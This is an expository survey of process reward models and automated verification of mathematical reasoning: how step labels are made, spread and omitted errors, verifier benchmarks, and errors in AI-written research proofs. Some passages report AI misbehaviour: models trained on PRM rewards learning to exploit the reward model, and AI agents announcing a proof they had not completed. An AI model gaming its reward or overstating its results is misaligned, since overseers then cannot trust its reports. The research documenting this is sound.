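In Google DeepMind's debate experiment, the judge decided only whether the final answer was right, so a solution with a faulty step could still count as a success. A process reward model (PRM) scores every step instead. The errors a PRM learns to catch depend largely on its training labels, almost all of which mark a particular step as right or wrong.

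### Step labels from people

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes PRM800K, a dataset OpenAI released in 2023 whose training set has about 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions. A model based on GPT-4 wrote the solutions to hard school mathematics problems, one step per line. Annotators read each solution from the top. They marked a step positive if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and also made progress. They marked it neutral if it lacked only progress, and negative otherwise. They knew the final answer but did not see a model solution, which might have biased them towards one method. For most of the data, they stopped at the first negative step.

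The researchers mostly gave annotators solutions that their current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. They reasoned that the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. That holds only if every wrong answer comes from a faulty step, but a spread error produces a wrong answer without any single step being faulty.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has 3,400 solutions by 12 open models, and the task is to name the earliest wrong step in each or to say that there is none. The test excludes later steps because it's hard to say what "correct" means after an error. If a solution has x = 2 where it should have x = 3, the algebra that follows may be valid and still give wrong numbers.

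The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three annotators agreed on the label, and added a fourth and fifth annotator where necessary. They discarded about 30% of the solutions for lack of agreement. They also discarded solutions (less than 1% of cases) that had a wrong answer but in which the annotators had found no faulty step.

Spread errors would most obviously appear in that last group, so the benchmark excludes them by design. The low figure suggests they are rare in solutions like these, which average between five and nine steps. But some may be among the 30%, because one annotator could blame line 3 of Anna's shopping plan and another could blame line 4. Difficulty is a simpler explanation for most of the disagreement, and Zheng and colleagues don't separate the two causes.

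### Labels without annotators

Because human labels are expensive, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with an estimate that needs only the correct final answer to each problem. To label a step, they had a language model finish the solution from that point eight times. "Hard" estimation labels the step 1 if at least one attempt reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise, while "soft" estimation uses the fraction of attempts that do. If three attempts succeed, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.375. They trained their PRM on hard labels.

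A label of this kind records whether the model can still reach the answer, not whether the step is right. Suppose a step is labeled good when at least one of eight attempts to continue from it succeeds. If the model recovers from a wrong step one time in ten, that step has a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of being labeled good. If a correct step leaves so much work that the model succeeds only one time in twenty, it has a 66% chance (0.95⁸) of being labeled bad.

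Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared hard labels with human labels on part of PRM800K. The two agreed on 61% to 67% of steps, depending on which model finished the solutions. When another model removed attempts that had succeeded by explicitly correcting the step, agreement rose to between 67% and 71%.

Labels based on answers are least useful when bad reasoning leads to a true conclusion. Kempe's theorem was true, so checking only whether his steps could still lead to "four colours are enough" would have revealed no fault in his proof. Among ProcessBench solutions with correct answers, annotators found a faulty step in 3.5% of solutions to grade-school problems and 51.8% of solutions to problems from Omni-MATH, its hardest olympiad set.

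A proof assistant can also supply labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) pairs each step with a counterpart in Lean and counts the step as correct if Lean accepts the counterpart. One solution needed a number larger than an arbitrary N and proposed n = 1. Lean accepted everything before step 4, where the solution tried to prove the bound, so steps 4 and 5 were marked as errors. In another case, the mathematics was sound, but the step was labeled a misapplied theorem because the Lean line named a library theorem in a form that the installed version didn't accept.

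How well a PRM finds the first error depends heavily on the quality of its training labels. ProcessBench's main measure is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a model that marks every solution correct scores zero. In Xie and colleagues' comparison, the Math-Shepherd PRM averaged 31.5, their own model, trained on cleaned labels, averaged 57.4, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, whose developers filtered a much larger set of labels, averaged 73.5. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also reports that the Qwen model did best overall and that a PRM trained on pseudo-labels did very badly.

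### One score for the whole solution

To choose between solutions, a developer has to combine the step scores. Suppose solution A has 100 steps that each score 0.99, while solution B has 99 steps that score 1 and one early step that scores 0.5:

| Rule | Solution A | Solution B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.99 | 0.50 | A |
| Average | 0.99 | 0.995 | B |
| Product | 0.37 | 0.50 | B |
| Last step only | 0.99 | 1.00 | B |

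*Math-Shepherd* uses the minimum step score, so a hundred slightly doubtful steps score the same as one. Lightman and colleagues use the product, which they interpret as the probability that every step is correct. Unlike the minimum and the average, the product accounts for accumulating uncertainty. It also favours short solutions, since ten steps at 0.99 each score 0.90.

Multiplying the scores gives that probability only if each one is the chance that the step is right given that all the earlier steps are right. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, train a PRM to estimate this directly. If h(t) is the chance that step t is the one where a so far correct solution goes wrong, the chance that a solution with T steps is right throughout is

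(1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T)).

The choice of rule also matters when the scores serve as training rewards. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, points out that a model with 99% accuracy per step gets 99 of 100 steps right on average, but has only a 37% chance of an error-free solution if errors are independent. At that accuracy, a reward that counts correct steps is already close to its maximum. Rewarding only error-free solutions gives the model little to learn from early in training. At 95% accuracy over 100 steps, the learning signal is about 0.006 times as strong as with a reward that counts correct steps. Emadi suggests starting with the count and shifting gradually to the stricter reward.

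### Error types that involve more than one step

Developers who want to know what kinds of mistake a PRM misses need an error taxonomy. Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBENCH*, built a test with nine categories and 6,216 problems. For eight of the categories, GPT-4o rewrote correct solutions, taken from PRM800K, so that they contained a particular fault:

| Category | Planted fault |
|---|---|
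| Non-redundancy | A step that the solution doesn't need |
| Non-circular logic | Reasoning that loops back to an earlier step |
| Empirical soundness | A statement that contradicts established facts |
| Step consistency | A step that contradicts another step |
| Domain consistency | A rule that is valid elsewhere but not here |
| Confidence invariance | A false statement made with great confidence |
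| Prerequisite sensitivity | A missing premise, assumption or condition |
| Deception resistance | A true-looking statement with a subtle alteration |

The ninth category contains no faulty solutions and tests whether a PRM accepts several correct solutions to the same problem. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the data and judged over 92% of the alterations correct and reasonable.

Contradiction and circularity are relations between steps. Song and colleagues define a contradiction as a conflict between step i and step j, which treats both steps alike, but their labels still mark particular steps as wrong. They can do this because GPT-4o changed a correct solution, so the altered step is the natural one to blame. A solution that a model wrote from scratch has no altered step. If one step gives a tank's volume as 40 litres and another as 50, the original problem may make clear which is wrong,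 but neither may be wrong by itself if the two steps use "volume" for different things.

Circular reasoning is similar. When step 3 relies on step 7 and step 7 relies on step 3, either could stand if the other had independent support. A missing premise isn't in any step, so an annotator has to mark the steps that needed it. On average, PRMBench marks 2.8 steps in its circular solutions, 2.5 in those with missing prerequisites and 1.6 in those with contradictions.

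### Why a narrow check must miss some errors

Any check with a narrow window that accepts every sound argument will also accept some flawed ones. The proof uses only the definition of a step-level check, which passes or fails each window and accepts an argument if every window passes.

Suppose the check accepts every sound argument, and suppose every window of a flawed argument F also occurs in some sound argument, possibly a different one for each window. The check passes every window of the sound arguments, so it passes every window of F and therefore accepts F.

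A word with two senses is enough to produce such an F. "Biweekly" can mean every two weeks or twice a week. Take line 1 of each argument as given, and let the checker see each later line together with the line before it:

| Line | Argument A | Argument B | Argument F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The choir meets once every two weeks. | The choir meets twice a week. | The choir meets once every two weeks. |
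| 2 | So it meets biweekly. | So it meets biweekly. | So it meets biweekly. |
| 3 | So it meets 5 times in ten weeks. | So it meets 20 times in ten weeks. | So it meets 20 times in ten weeks. |

A and B are sound because each uses the word in only one sense. F is wrong by a factor of four. But lines 1 and 2 of F occur together in A, and lines 2 and 3 occur together in B. So a check that accepts both A and B also accepts F, no matter how careful it is.

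Making the check random barely helps. If it wrongly rejects each sound argument at most 1% of the time, it also rejects each of F's windows at most 1% of the time. F has two windows, so by the union bound the check rejects F at most 2% of the time.

The converse also holds. If F has a window that occurs in no sound argument, a check that fails exactly such windows rejects F and still accepts every sound argument, though people may not be able to build that check. In the list of numbers that supposedly don't divide 2⁶⁷ − 1, the line for 193,707,721 is false whatever surrounds it, so its window alone shows that the argument is unsound, but for decades nobody could recognise this. Such an error is hidden because the checker can't recognise the evidence in the window, whereas in a spread error like the choir's, no single window contains the evidence.

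The proof does not apply to a checker that has a wider window or sees a definition attached to each line, as in the example of Maya's lamp. It also does not apply to a checker that rejects all ambiguous words, but such a checker would reject A and B as written.

Emadi used an automated rule to check whether the calculations in each step of 50 solutions to grade-school problems were numerically consistent. Eight solutions, each 23 to 48 steps long, ended in a wrong answer even though the rule passed at least 80% of their steps. In six of them, it passed every step. But the rule couldn't detect a wrong setup or a misreported final answer, so some of the six may contain a single bad step that a better checker would have found. Emadi calls the results illustrative, and they are weak evidence of how often a trained PRM would fail.

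### Most PRMs read everything so far

PRMs learn from a separate right-or-wrong label for each step, but their input can include all the earlier steps, so their design does not rule out detecting spread errors. When Zhang and colleagues write that most PRMs assess each step in isolation, this describes the training labels rather than the input. The PRM of Lightman and colleagues goes through the solution once and predicts a label at the end of each step, with all the earlier text available. Xie and colleagues' formula for a step score likewise takes the problem and every step up to the current one, and *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a prompt with the same contents.

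At line 3 of F, such a model still has line 1 in its window, so it can use the fact that the choir meets every two weeks. By the last step its window is the whole argument, so the proof about narrow windows doesn't apply. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* that the full text up to the last step is enough to settle whether the solution is correct. When they trained a PRM from final answers alone and took its highest error estimate as the verdict on the whole solution, it learned to judge only at the end, in effect reviewing the whole argument, and gave trivial scores everywhere else.

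*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) scores a whole solution by the score of its last step, which picked answers marginally better than the product of all the step scores did. Lightman and colleagues had found the product best among the rules they tried, but they didn't try the last step's score.

A PRM still can't look ahead. In Kempe's proof, it would have to accept the claim about E's blue-yellow chain, which was true when he made it, and then detect two lines later that a swap had made the claim out of date. The PRM has the information it needs by then, but whether it uses that information depends on its training.

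### What the labels leave out

The most fundamental difficulty is that one step has to be blamed for each error. Jia and colleagues state that a chain of reasoning is correct if and only if every step is. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) makes this a definition with two axioms. The final answer is correct if every step is correct, and incorrect if any step is incorrect. Non-local errors can't exist under these axioms, because a wrong answer means by definition that some step is incorrect. The blame falls on the first step after which no correct solution is possible.

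That rule is convenient for training because it always yields a label. If Anna could still follow line 3 of her plan with "but she can't afford both", the rule labels line 3 correct and line 4 wrong. A PRM could learn to flag an error at line 4, but it can't learn which of the two purchases was the mistake, because the plan doesn't determine that. An error spread across steps may therefore be detectable even though it can't, in principle, be located in any one of them.

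The other gaps look fixable. If annotators stop at the first error in a solution with a slip in step 2 and a shifted quantifier in step 9, only the slip enters the training data. They could instead continue, judging each later step as if the earlier results were right. This takes more work and needs a clear convention, but PRMBench already marks several steps per solution.

Changing how a process reward model's step scores are combined is easy, but it helps only with drift. If every step scores 1, the minimum, the average and the product are all 1.

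To label an omission, an annotator has to attach the label to a step. ProcessBench counts a missing condition or justification as an error if it affects the solution's validity, and an annotator can mark the step that relied on the missing part. *LeanPRM* is stricter and marks the first step without adequate justification, even if the step is true. Its researchers suspect that this difference explains most of their model's shortfall on ProcessBench, but they haven't tested it. Neither convention helps when no later step depends on the gap, as when a proof by cases leaves out the last case. Step labels also miss the error in the film question from Chu and colleagues, where all five steps were right and only the submitted answer was wrong. An extra label at the end for whether the argument answers the question would cover both problems.

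The training data could also include more errors of this kind. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* shows how to produce labelled errors in bulk by automatically building correct and faulty chains of logic. Each step lists its supporting facts, the rule it applies and its conclusion, and is labelled according to whether it's valid given the steps before it. Every planted error is therefore located in a single step. The choir example suggests that errors spread across several steps could be planted by joining the beginning of one sound argument to the end of another that shares an ambiguous line with it. The label would go on the first line at which no single reading of the ambiguous line makes all the steps so far hold.

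### How PRMs do on contradictions and circles

If PRMs were structurally blind to relations between steps, they should do much worse on contradictions than on plain falsehoods. PRMBench's scores from 2025 don't show that for the best of them. The figures below are on a scale of 0 to 100 that allows for a model's general tendency to pass or fail steps:

| Planted fault | Average of 14 PRMs | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | DeepSeek-R1 | People |
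|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction between steps | 58.1 | 71.1 | 68.5 | 85.0 |
| Circular reasoning | 52.9 | 58.8 | 62.7 | 81.7 |
| Missing prerequisite | 54.4 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 81.6 |
| Redundant step | 50.5 | 50.4 | 63.0 | 80.2 |
| Statement contrary to fact | 61.5 | 73.7 | 68.2 | 84.8 |
| Confident false statement | 64.2 | 78.6 | 75.4 | 86.1 |

The strongest PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored almost as well on contradictions as on factual errors. DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model that Song and colleagues prompted to criticise the solutions, did equally well on both, though they tested it on only 394 problems.

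The PRMs did much worse on circular reasoning and missing prerequisites. The training labels are a likely cause of the poor results on circular reasoning. Song and colleagues class circularity as a form of redundancy, and a step that repeats something true is still true. Such a step would usually be labeled neutral in PRM800K, and Lightman and colleagues got their best results by counting neutral steps as good. A PRM trained this way learns to accept harmless repetition, and its score on redundant steps is even lower.

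Missing prerequisites fit the structural explanation better, since there's no text to mark. But DeepSeek-R1 could read the whole solution, including the later steps, and scored only three points higher than the best PRM. People scored 81.6, so the omission can be detected from the text. All these models are old, so the scores are better evidence of which errors are relatively hard than of how well a current model would do.

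The planted faults may also be easier to detect than natural errors, because GPT-4o inserted them into correct solutions and could have left traces of the edit. Song and colleagues give one natural example, a solution by OpenAI's o1 in which step 5 conflicted with step 3. The Math-Shepherd PRM missed the conflict. Another PRM, ReasonEval-34B, flagged step 5 but also wrongly flagged step 4.

### Training on step rewards alone

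Palandye, Glick and Kaul found that rewarding individual steps can raise accuracy while making the reasoning as a whole less coherent. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), they trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on grade-school problems. One version earned a reward for the share of its steps that matched calculations in a reference solution, and another only for the right final answer. They then examined the reasoning on 45 questions for contradictions, unsupported jumps and similar faults:

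| Reward | Correct answers | Solutions with valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| Final answer only | 53.8% | 40% |
| 90% steps, 10% final answer | 61.1% | 60% |

GPT-4o, which classified the errors, often found contradictions in the solutions of the model rewarded only for steps. These solutions were also the longest, averaging about 6.5 more steps than the reference, compared with 3.6 for the model rewarded only for answers. The paper's figures suggest that the steps-only model's reasoning was less valid, although the abstract describes it as more valid. Each version was trained only once, and 22% of 45 questions is 10 solutions, so the results are suggestive at best. The rewards came from matching calculations rather than from a PRM.

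When a PRM is the only source of reward, the model being trained may learn to exploit the PRM's mistakes, as the model in Google DeepMind's experiment did with its judge. Gadetsky and colleagues saw this happen with a PRM trained on human step labels. Training collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and lasted several hundred for a 1.5-billion-parameter one.

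Gadetsky and colleagues also trained a PRM without any labels, using a language model's own estimates of where the first error most likely was. Both mathematics models completed their training with this PRM and showed no sign of exploiting it. A general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model learned to exploit both this PRM and the supervised one. They haven't established why the unsupervised PRM was harder to exploit. It was worse at locating errors than the best supervised PRMs, so a good score on ProcessBench doesn't guarantee a reward that is hard to exploit.

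Zhang and colleagues' design prevents a model from exploiting a PRM by padding solutions with harmless steps, because the reward for step t, log(1 − h(t)), is never above zero. The rewards add up to the logarithm of the estimated chance that the whole solution is right. In their experiments, training on these rewards alone worked about as well as training on verified answers. But they trained the PRM to treat every step as correct if the final answer was right, so a bad argument that reaches the right answer still earns the maximum reward.

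## How often it happens: multi-hop answers, olympiad proofs and altered papers

The labels used to train PRMs nearly always attribute errors to a particular step, so they can't show how often an argument fails when every step is right. Chu and colleagues measured this for multi-hop questions, which need facts from several passages, such as which of two films' directors was born first.

The researchers drew 1,300 questions from three public collections. Two people removed those whose supplied passages didn't settle the answer, leaving 866. Three models (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Ministral-3-8B) answered each question in numbered steps followed by a final answer, giving 2,598 responses. Two annotators judged each response, and another settled their disagreements. The annotators assessed the steps before seeing the model's final answer, and learned the correct answer only at the end.

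A response had to pass three tests. Each step had to follow from the passages or earlier steps, the reasoning had to address the question, and the steps, if true, had to establish the submitted answer. A response with a *local-global gap* passes the first test but fails at least one of the others.

The annotators found 145 such responses, or 5.6% of all responses and 7.0% of those with sound steps. Of the 313 responses that missed the question or didn't establish their answer, 46.3% had no faulty step. Of the 145 responses, 132 were among the 484 with wrong answers, and the other 13 had correct answers.

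| Failure | What goes wrong | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Answer decoupling | The steps establish the correct answer, but the model submits another | 69 |
| Path deviation | The steps pursue something the question didn't ask | 51 |
| Incomplete reasoning | The steps pursue the right thing but don't get as far as an answer | 25 |

The film question is a case of answer decoupling, because the model's steps pointed to "Moonstruck" but it answered "Please Give". If it had instead worked out which film came out first, that would have been path deviation. If it had found only one director's birth year and then named a film, its reasoning would have been incomplete.

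A checker that treated the submitted answer as one more step could reject 98 of the 145 responses, because their steps don't establish that answer. In the other 47, or 1.8% of all responses, the answer follows from the steps, so a checker has to compare the reasoning with the question to find the fault.

### Checking the evidence, the question and the answer

Chu and colleagues tested three automatic evidence checkers, called RAGAS, VeriScore and AlignScore, which compare a model's claims with the passages. They also tested two judges that never see the passages. One asks whether the reasoning pursues what the question asked, and the other asks whether the steps establish the submitted answer. They set each detector to flag at most 5% of the 1,914 responses that had passed all three tests. The table gives the share of each kind of failure that the detectors caught:

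| Detector | All local-global gaps | Path deviation | Answer decoupling | Unsound steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGAS | 11.0% | 9.8% | 8.7% | 40.8% |
| VeriScore | 9.7% | 11.8% | 10.1% | 39.5% |
| AlignScore | 6.2% | 3.9% | 10.1% | 10.9% |
| Question judge | 42.1% | 66.7% | 17.4% | 51.8% |
| Answer judge | 42.8% | 13.7% | 56.5% | 13.7% |

The evidence checkers do badly on the gap because the passages support the steps. Flagging responses at random would catch about 5%. Each of the other judges mainly catches the failure it was designed for, so a developer would need both. False alarms are still a problem even with both. The answer judge found 62 of the 145 gaps at a setting that allowed it to flag up to 95 sound responses.

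### Training the links between question, steps and answer

Chu and colleagues also developed a training method, E-Closure, that uses altered examples. If an editor changes a fact in the passages, the first step that depends on it should change. If the question asks for something else, the reasoning should change, and if the reasoning changes, the answer should too. For example, if the passages gave Holofcener's year of birth as 1920, the model should switch its answer to "Please Give". Training rewards the switch in both directions, so a model can't succeed by always preferring the same output.

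The researchers compared E-Closure with untuned models and with ordinary fine-tuning on good responses. These are averages over the three models and three collections, with the last column calculated from the two before it:

| Training | Correct answers | Sound steps | Local-global gap | Gap as a share of responses with sound steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 75.5% | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 87.8% | 92.6% | 10.7% | 11.6% |
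| E-Closure | 92.8% | 95.2% | 6.2% | 6.5% |

After E-Closure training, the gap was slightly more common across all responses but slightly less common among those with sound steps. Only a response with sound steps can count as a gap, so a method that repairs steps also creates more chances for one. Ordinary fine-tuning made the gap more common by both measures, even though it improved both the steps and the answers.

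GPT-5.6 Sol judged these responses, with a human audit of 90 questions. The same model had also built and checked the altered training examples, so its judgments could favour the tuned models over the untuned ones.

The gap rate also varied widely among untuned models, from 0.4% for Qwen3-32B on one collection of questions to 11.0% for Qwen3-8B on another, so a different mix of questions would give a different average. All three models are small by current standards, and the two Qwen models ran with their longer "thinking" mode turned off. The study therefore gives little idea of the gap rate for a current frontier model.

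### Olympiad proofs and lenient verifiers

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collects 200 proofs that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for 80 recent competition problems, including some from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Fifty-two annotators, most of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, labelled all 1,860 steps. Each proof went through three rounds of review after the first, and the work took more than 500 hours.

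The annotators marked 780 steps (42%) as wrong. The study's accuracy figures imply that 158 of the 200 proofs had at least one wrong step. Any step that relied on a wrong step also counted as wrong, so the 42% can include steps where the model made no new mistake. If one line says that 1 + 1 = 3 and the next correctly adds 5 to get 8, both count as wrong. The flawed proofs averaged about five wrong steps each, and some of these may come from a single mistake.

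Pandit and colleagues then asked 29 models to judge the steps. The weaker ones accepted almost everything:

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4% | 78.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1% | 78.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 43.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5% | 22.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.4% | 10.1% |

Two proofs show the kind of error such a verifier misses. In the first, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to show that two polynomials were identical, but showed only that they were equal at one point. Different polynomials can also be equal at a point, as x² and 2x − 1 are at x = 1. The model then matched the coefficients of its two polynomials, which is valid only if they are identical.

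In the second, Claude Sonnet 4 split a problem about a number α into cases. It claimed that any α that is not an even integer can be written as an odd whole number plus a fraction of at least 2/3. A counterexample is 2.2, which is an even whole number plus 0.2. The annotators pointed out that the proof had ignored such numbers.

ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B accepted both steps, even though it had the whole proof and each claim was visibly broader than the reason given for it. More context would not have helped, so the errors got through because Seed-OSS-36B did not judge the steps strictly enough. The missing case was also easier to catch than it might have been, because the model that wrote the proof had claimed that its cases covered everything, and annotators could mark that claim as false.

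### Newer verifiers on the same proofs

Verifiers have not clearly improved on this benchmark since 2025. Pandit and colleagues score them by balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the two columns in the table above. GPT-5 scored 85.8. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on GPT-5.4 with the same prompt, and it scored 85.3. When they used their own prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 62.5% of the wrong steps.

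*LeanPRM* scores verifiers on whole proofs by averaging their accuracy on flawed proofs and on correct ones. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 86.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol 85.5, compared with 89.7 for GPT-5 in the original study. But the prompts differed, and the benchmark has only 42 correct proofs. Wrongly rejecting one more of them lowers the score by 1.2 points, so these differences could come from a handful of proofs. Scores may also have stopped improving because verifiers and annotators apply different standards for how much justification a step needs.

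Pooling several judgements helps more than one would expect from the models used. When Wang and colleagues had three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, discuss their findings, balanced F1 rose to 82.3, 13 points above the best single copy. A majority vote did much worse than discussion because judges seldom flagged exactly the same step. Most of the benefit came from keeping errors that only one judge had noticed. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, found about 90% of the wrong steps by running GPT-5.4 mini eight times and rejecting every step flagged in at least one run. This method also accumulates the false alarms from all eight runs.

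Barkallah and colleagues reduced the false alarms by first having the model rewrite each proof as short blocks. Each block states its premises and conclusion, and the verifier checks the block together with the exact statements of the earlier results the block uses. Over eight runs, this method flagged 28% fewer correct steps per proof than asking the model to judge the original steps.

In one of their examples, a proof uses an earlier result as if it were stronger than it is. The result is that a set S cannot contain both a number d and its negative −d. A later lemma treats this as meaning that all the nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. A reader who doesn't look back could easily accept the lemma, but the rewritten version puts the original result next to where the proof uses it.

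A verifier can also reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason. On *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a benchmark of more advanced proofs, verifiers' average balanced F1 fell by 9.0 points when their reasons and the error locations they gave also had to match the experts' notes. Under this stricter scoring, the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 65.1.

### Why an omission leaves no step to mark

If somebody removes "add the eggs" from a cake recipe, every remaining line still makes sense. A cook can notice the gap only by knowing the cake needs eggs or by finding them in the ingredient list.

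A checker that judges each sentence by itself will also accept a sound argument after somebody deletes a sentence from it, because its verdicts on the remaining sentences stay the same. If the checker is also given the neighbouring sentences, only the passages around the cut change, and these may still read smoothly.

An annotator can sometimes mark a later step that relied on the missing part, but a forgotten case in a proof may leave no such step. Pandit and colleagues told their annotators to mark the last step for such an omission, since it leaves "no concrete step to mark". This label records that the proof has an error, but a verifier trained on it learns little about where the error is, since the last step may be a routine sentence that would be correct if the proof had included the missing case.

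*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested how well AI reviewers notice deletions and other errors in published research. Working with Anthropic's Claude, Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, ten in each. Models found nearly all the errors in the first set, and Litvak had to delete text as well as alter it to make the errors hard enough. In the final set, some papers were missing a necessary statistical transformation or the explanation of a key measure.

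| Reviewer | Errors caught out of 100 | Comments on the ten papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (high reasoning) | 71 | 512 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 |
| Refine.ink, a commercial tool | 57 | 305 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (thinking) | 52 | 227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Reviewer3, a commercial tool | 30 | 125 |
| All systems together | 93 | – |

Different systems often found different errors, so pooling their findings helped a great deal. Running the same model three times found no new errors, unlike in the experiments with olympiad proofs. All seven errors that every system missed were deletions.

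In one of these seven cases, Litvak had removed a paper's statements about preregistration (publishing a plan before collecting data) and its assurance that the authors had reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Suppose researchers measure 20 unrelated outcomes that their treatment doesn't affect, and each has a 5% chance of looking significant by accident. There is a 64% chance that at least one will. If they report only that one, every sentence in the paper can be true and the statistics correctly calculated, but the evidence is far weaker than it looks. A careful reviewer would ask whether there were other measures, but no system did.

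A checklist is the natural remedy because it turns each possible omission into a question a reviewer can answer. Reviewers of psychology papers could ask every time whether the authors reported all their measures. For a proof, part of the list can come from the problem statement, which specifies the numbers or shapes the cases have to cover. But a reviewer using a checklist will find only the omissions its writer anticipated.

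The test has some large gaps. Litvak didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments per paper, and nobody checked whether the ones that matched no planted error were right. Another language model decided which comments matched, and Litvak checked only some of the planted errors and matches by hand. Some deletions were clearly harder for the systems to find than any other error, but the paper doesn't report how many of the 100 errors were deletions, so the share of deletions they missed is unknown.

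### Why the rates cannot be pooled

The studies use different units, so the same fault can look common in one and rare in another. Take a ten-step argument and two possible faults:

| Fault | Chu and colleagues | Pandit and colleagues | Litvak |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong figure in step 3 that every later step uses | One response with unsound steps | Eight wrong steps | One planted error |
| A missing case, with every written step sound | One local-global gap | One wrong step, the last | One planted error |

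The percentages also measure different things. The 7.0% for multi-hop answers is how often sound steps failed to support an answer to the question. The 42% for olympiad proofs is the share of steps that were wrong or relied on something wrong, and it doesn't separate non-local errors from simple slips. Every flawed proof in that benchmark has at least one step marked wrong, because the annotators had to mark one even when the fault was an omission.

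Litvak chose how many errors to plant in the psychology papers, so the seven that every system missed show only how hard those errors were to find. Published papers may contain far more omissions or far fewer. Litvak spread the planted errors evenly over the chosen categories because nobody knows how common each category is in published papers.

To get a rate for proofs comparable with the 7.0%, annotators would have to judge separately whether each proof's written steps, if all true, prove the statement. Pandit and colleagues' annotators had to write a justification whenever they marked the last step because of a missing case. Counting those justifications would give a first estimate of how often frontier models' olympiad proofs fail this way.

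## AI-written research proofs: checking by step, as a whole and by machine

Olympiad graders can consult a known solution, but research proofs rarely come with one, so a wrong proof may pass as correct until somebody finds the error. In February 2026 OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems of First Proof, a test made of questions from mathematicians' own research whose answers they had not yet published. The company thought its proof for problem 2 was probably correct. It reversed that view six days later in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), after commentary from the organisers and further analysis by other mathematicians. It still thought at least five of its other proofs had a high chance of being correct.

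### Drafts that passed review and then failed

Later failures involved stronger models and more reviewing. In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Liu (2026) describes a manuscript by Q. Tang on a conjecture that two bases constructed in different ways are the same. GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof and OpenAI's coding agent Codex reviewed it. A verification program called OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error, which invalidated the repaired proof.

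Another draft was about elliptic curves, which are curves given by a certain kind of cubic equation. Number theorists study such a curve through a map to it from another curve, called a modular curve. Each curve has a natural quantity to integrate along it, and the map matches these quantities up to a constant factor. In 1971 Yuri Manin conjectured that for a suitably chosen elliptic curve the factor is always 1 or −1. Chi, Liu and Nie (2026) prove this in *On The Manin Constant*. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra had checked an early draft in twelve independent rounds and found no error. OSVerify found an error that affected three places, although it ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than Astra.

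The AI agents working on the conjecture had earlier announced a proof when they had proved only a weaker statement. The finished paper narrows the constant to 1 or 2 (ignoring its sign) and then excludes 2 by two different arguments, so the theorem would still be proved if one of them contained a mistake.

OSVerify also found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems in mathematics. OpenAI's internal checks had missed these mistakes, and experts confirmed them. The main conclusions of all eleven still held after revision. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, about half of them unverified. Within days it withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen.

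A sign error is an ordinary slip, because the line is wrong regardless of the lines around it. The agents' premature claim about the Manin constant was a non-local error, since a proof can be correct in every step and still establish too little to support its conclusion. Liu doesn't describe the mathematics of the other mistakes, so they may be slips or spread errors. They weren't hidden errors, because OSVerify could identify each of them. Twelve failed searches are therefore weak evidence that an error can't be found, since reviewers who all read a proof in the same way can all miss the same thing.

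Liu describes one other mistake in enough detail to classify it. Rethlas, an AI agent that writes proofs, needed a theorem from a copyrighted book. It has to quote every outside result in full, which would have meant copying from the book, so it cited a survey instead. But the survey leaves out the part of the theorem that the proof needed. The mistake is in a single step, but a checker can see it only by looking outside the proof, at the survey itself.

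Such citations turned up again when First Proof's organisers had experts referee 39 AI solutions to a second set of ten problems. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the problems had at least one solution that passed. But referees repeatedly found solutions that treated routine parts in great detail and glossed over the hardest steps. Some solutions attributed a key claim to "standard arguments" or cited papers that don't contain it. A checker that averages scores over all steps would rate such a proof highly, because most of the steps are careful.

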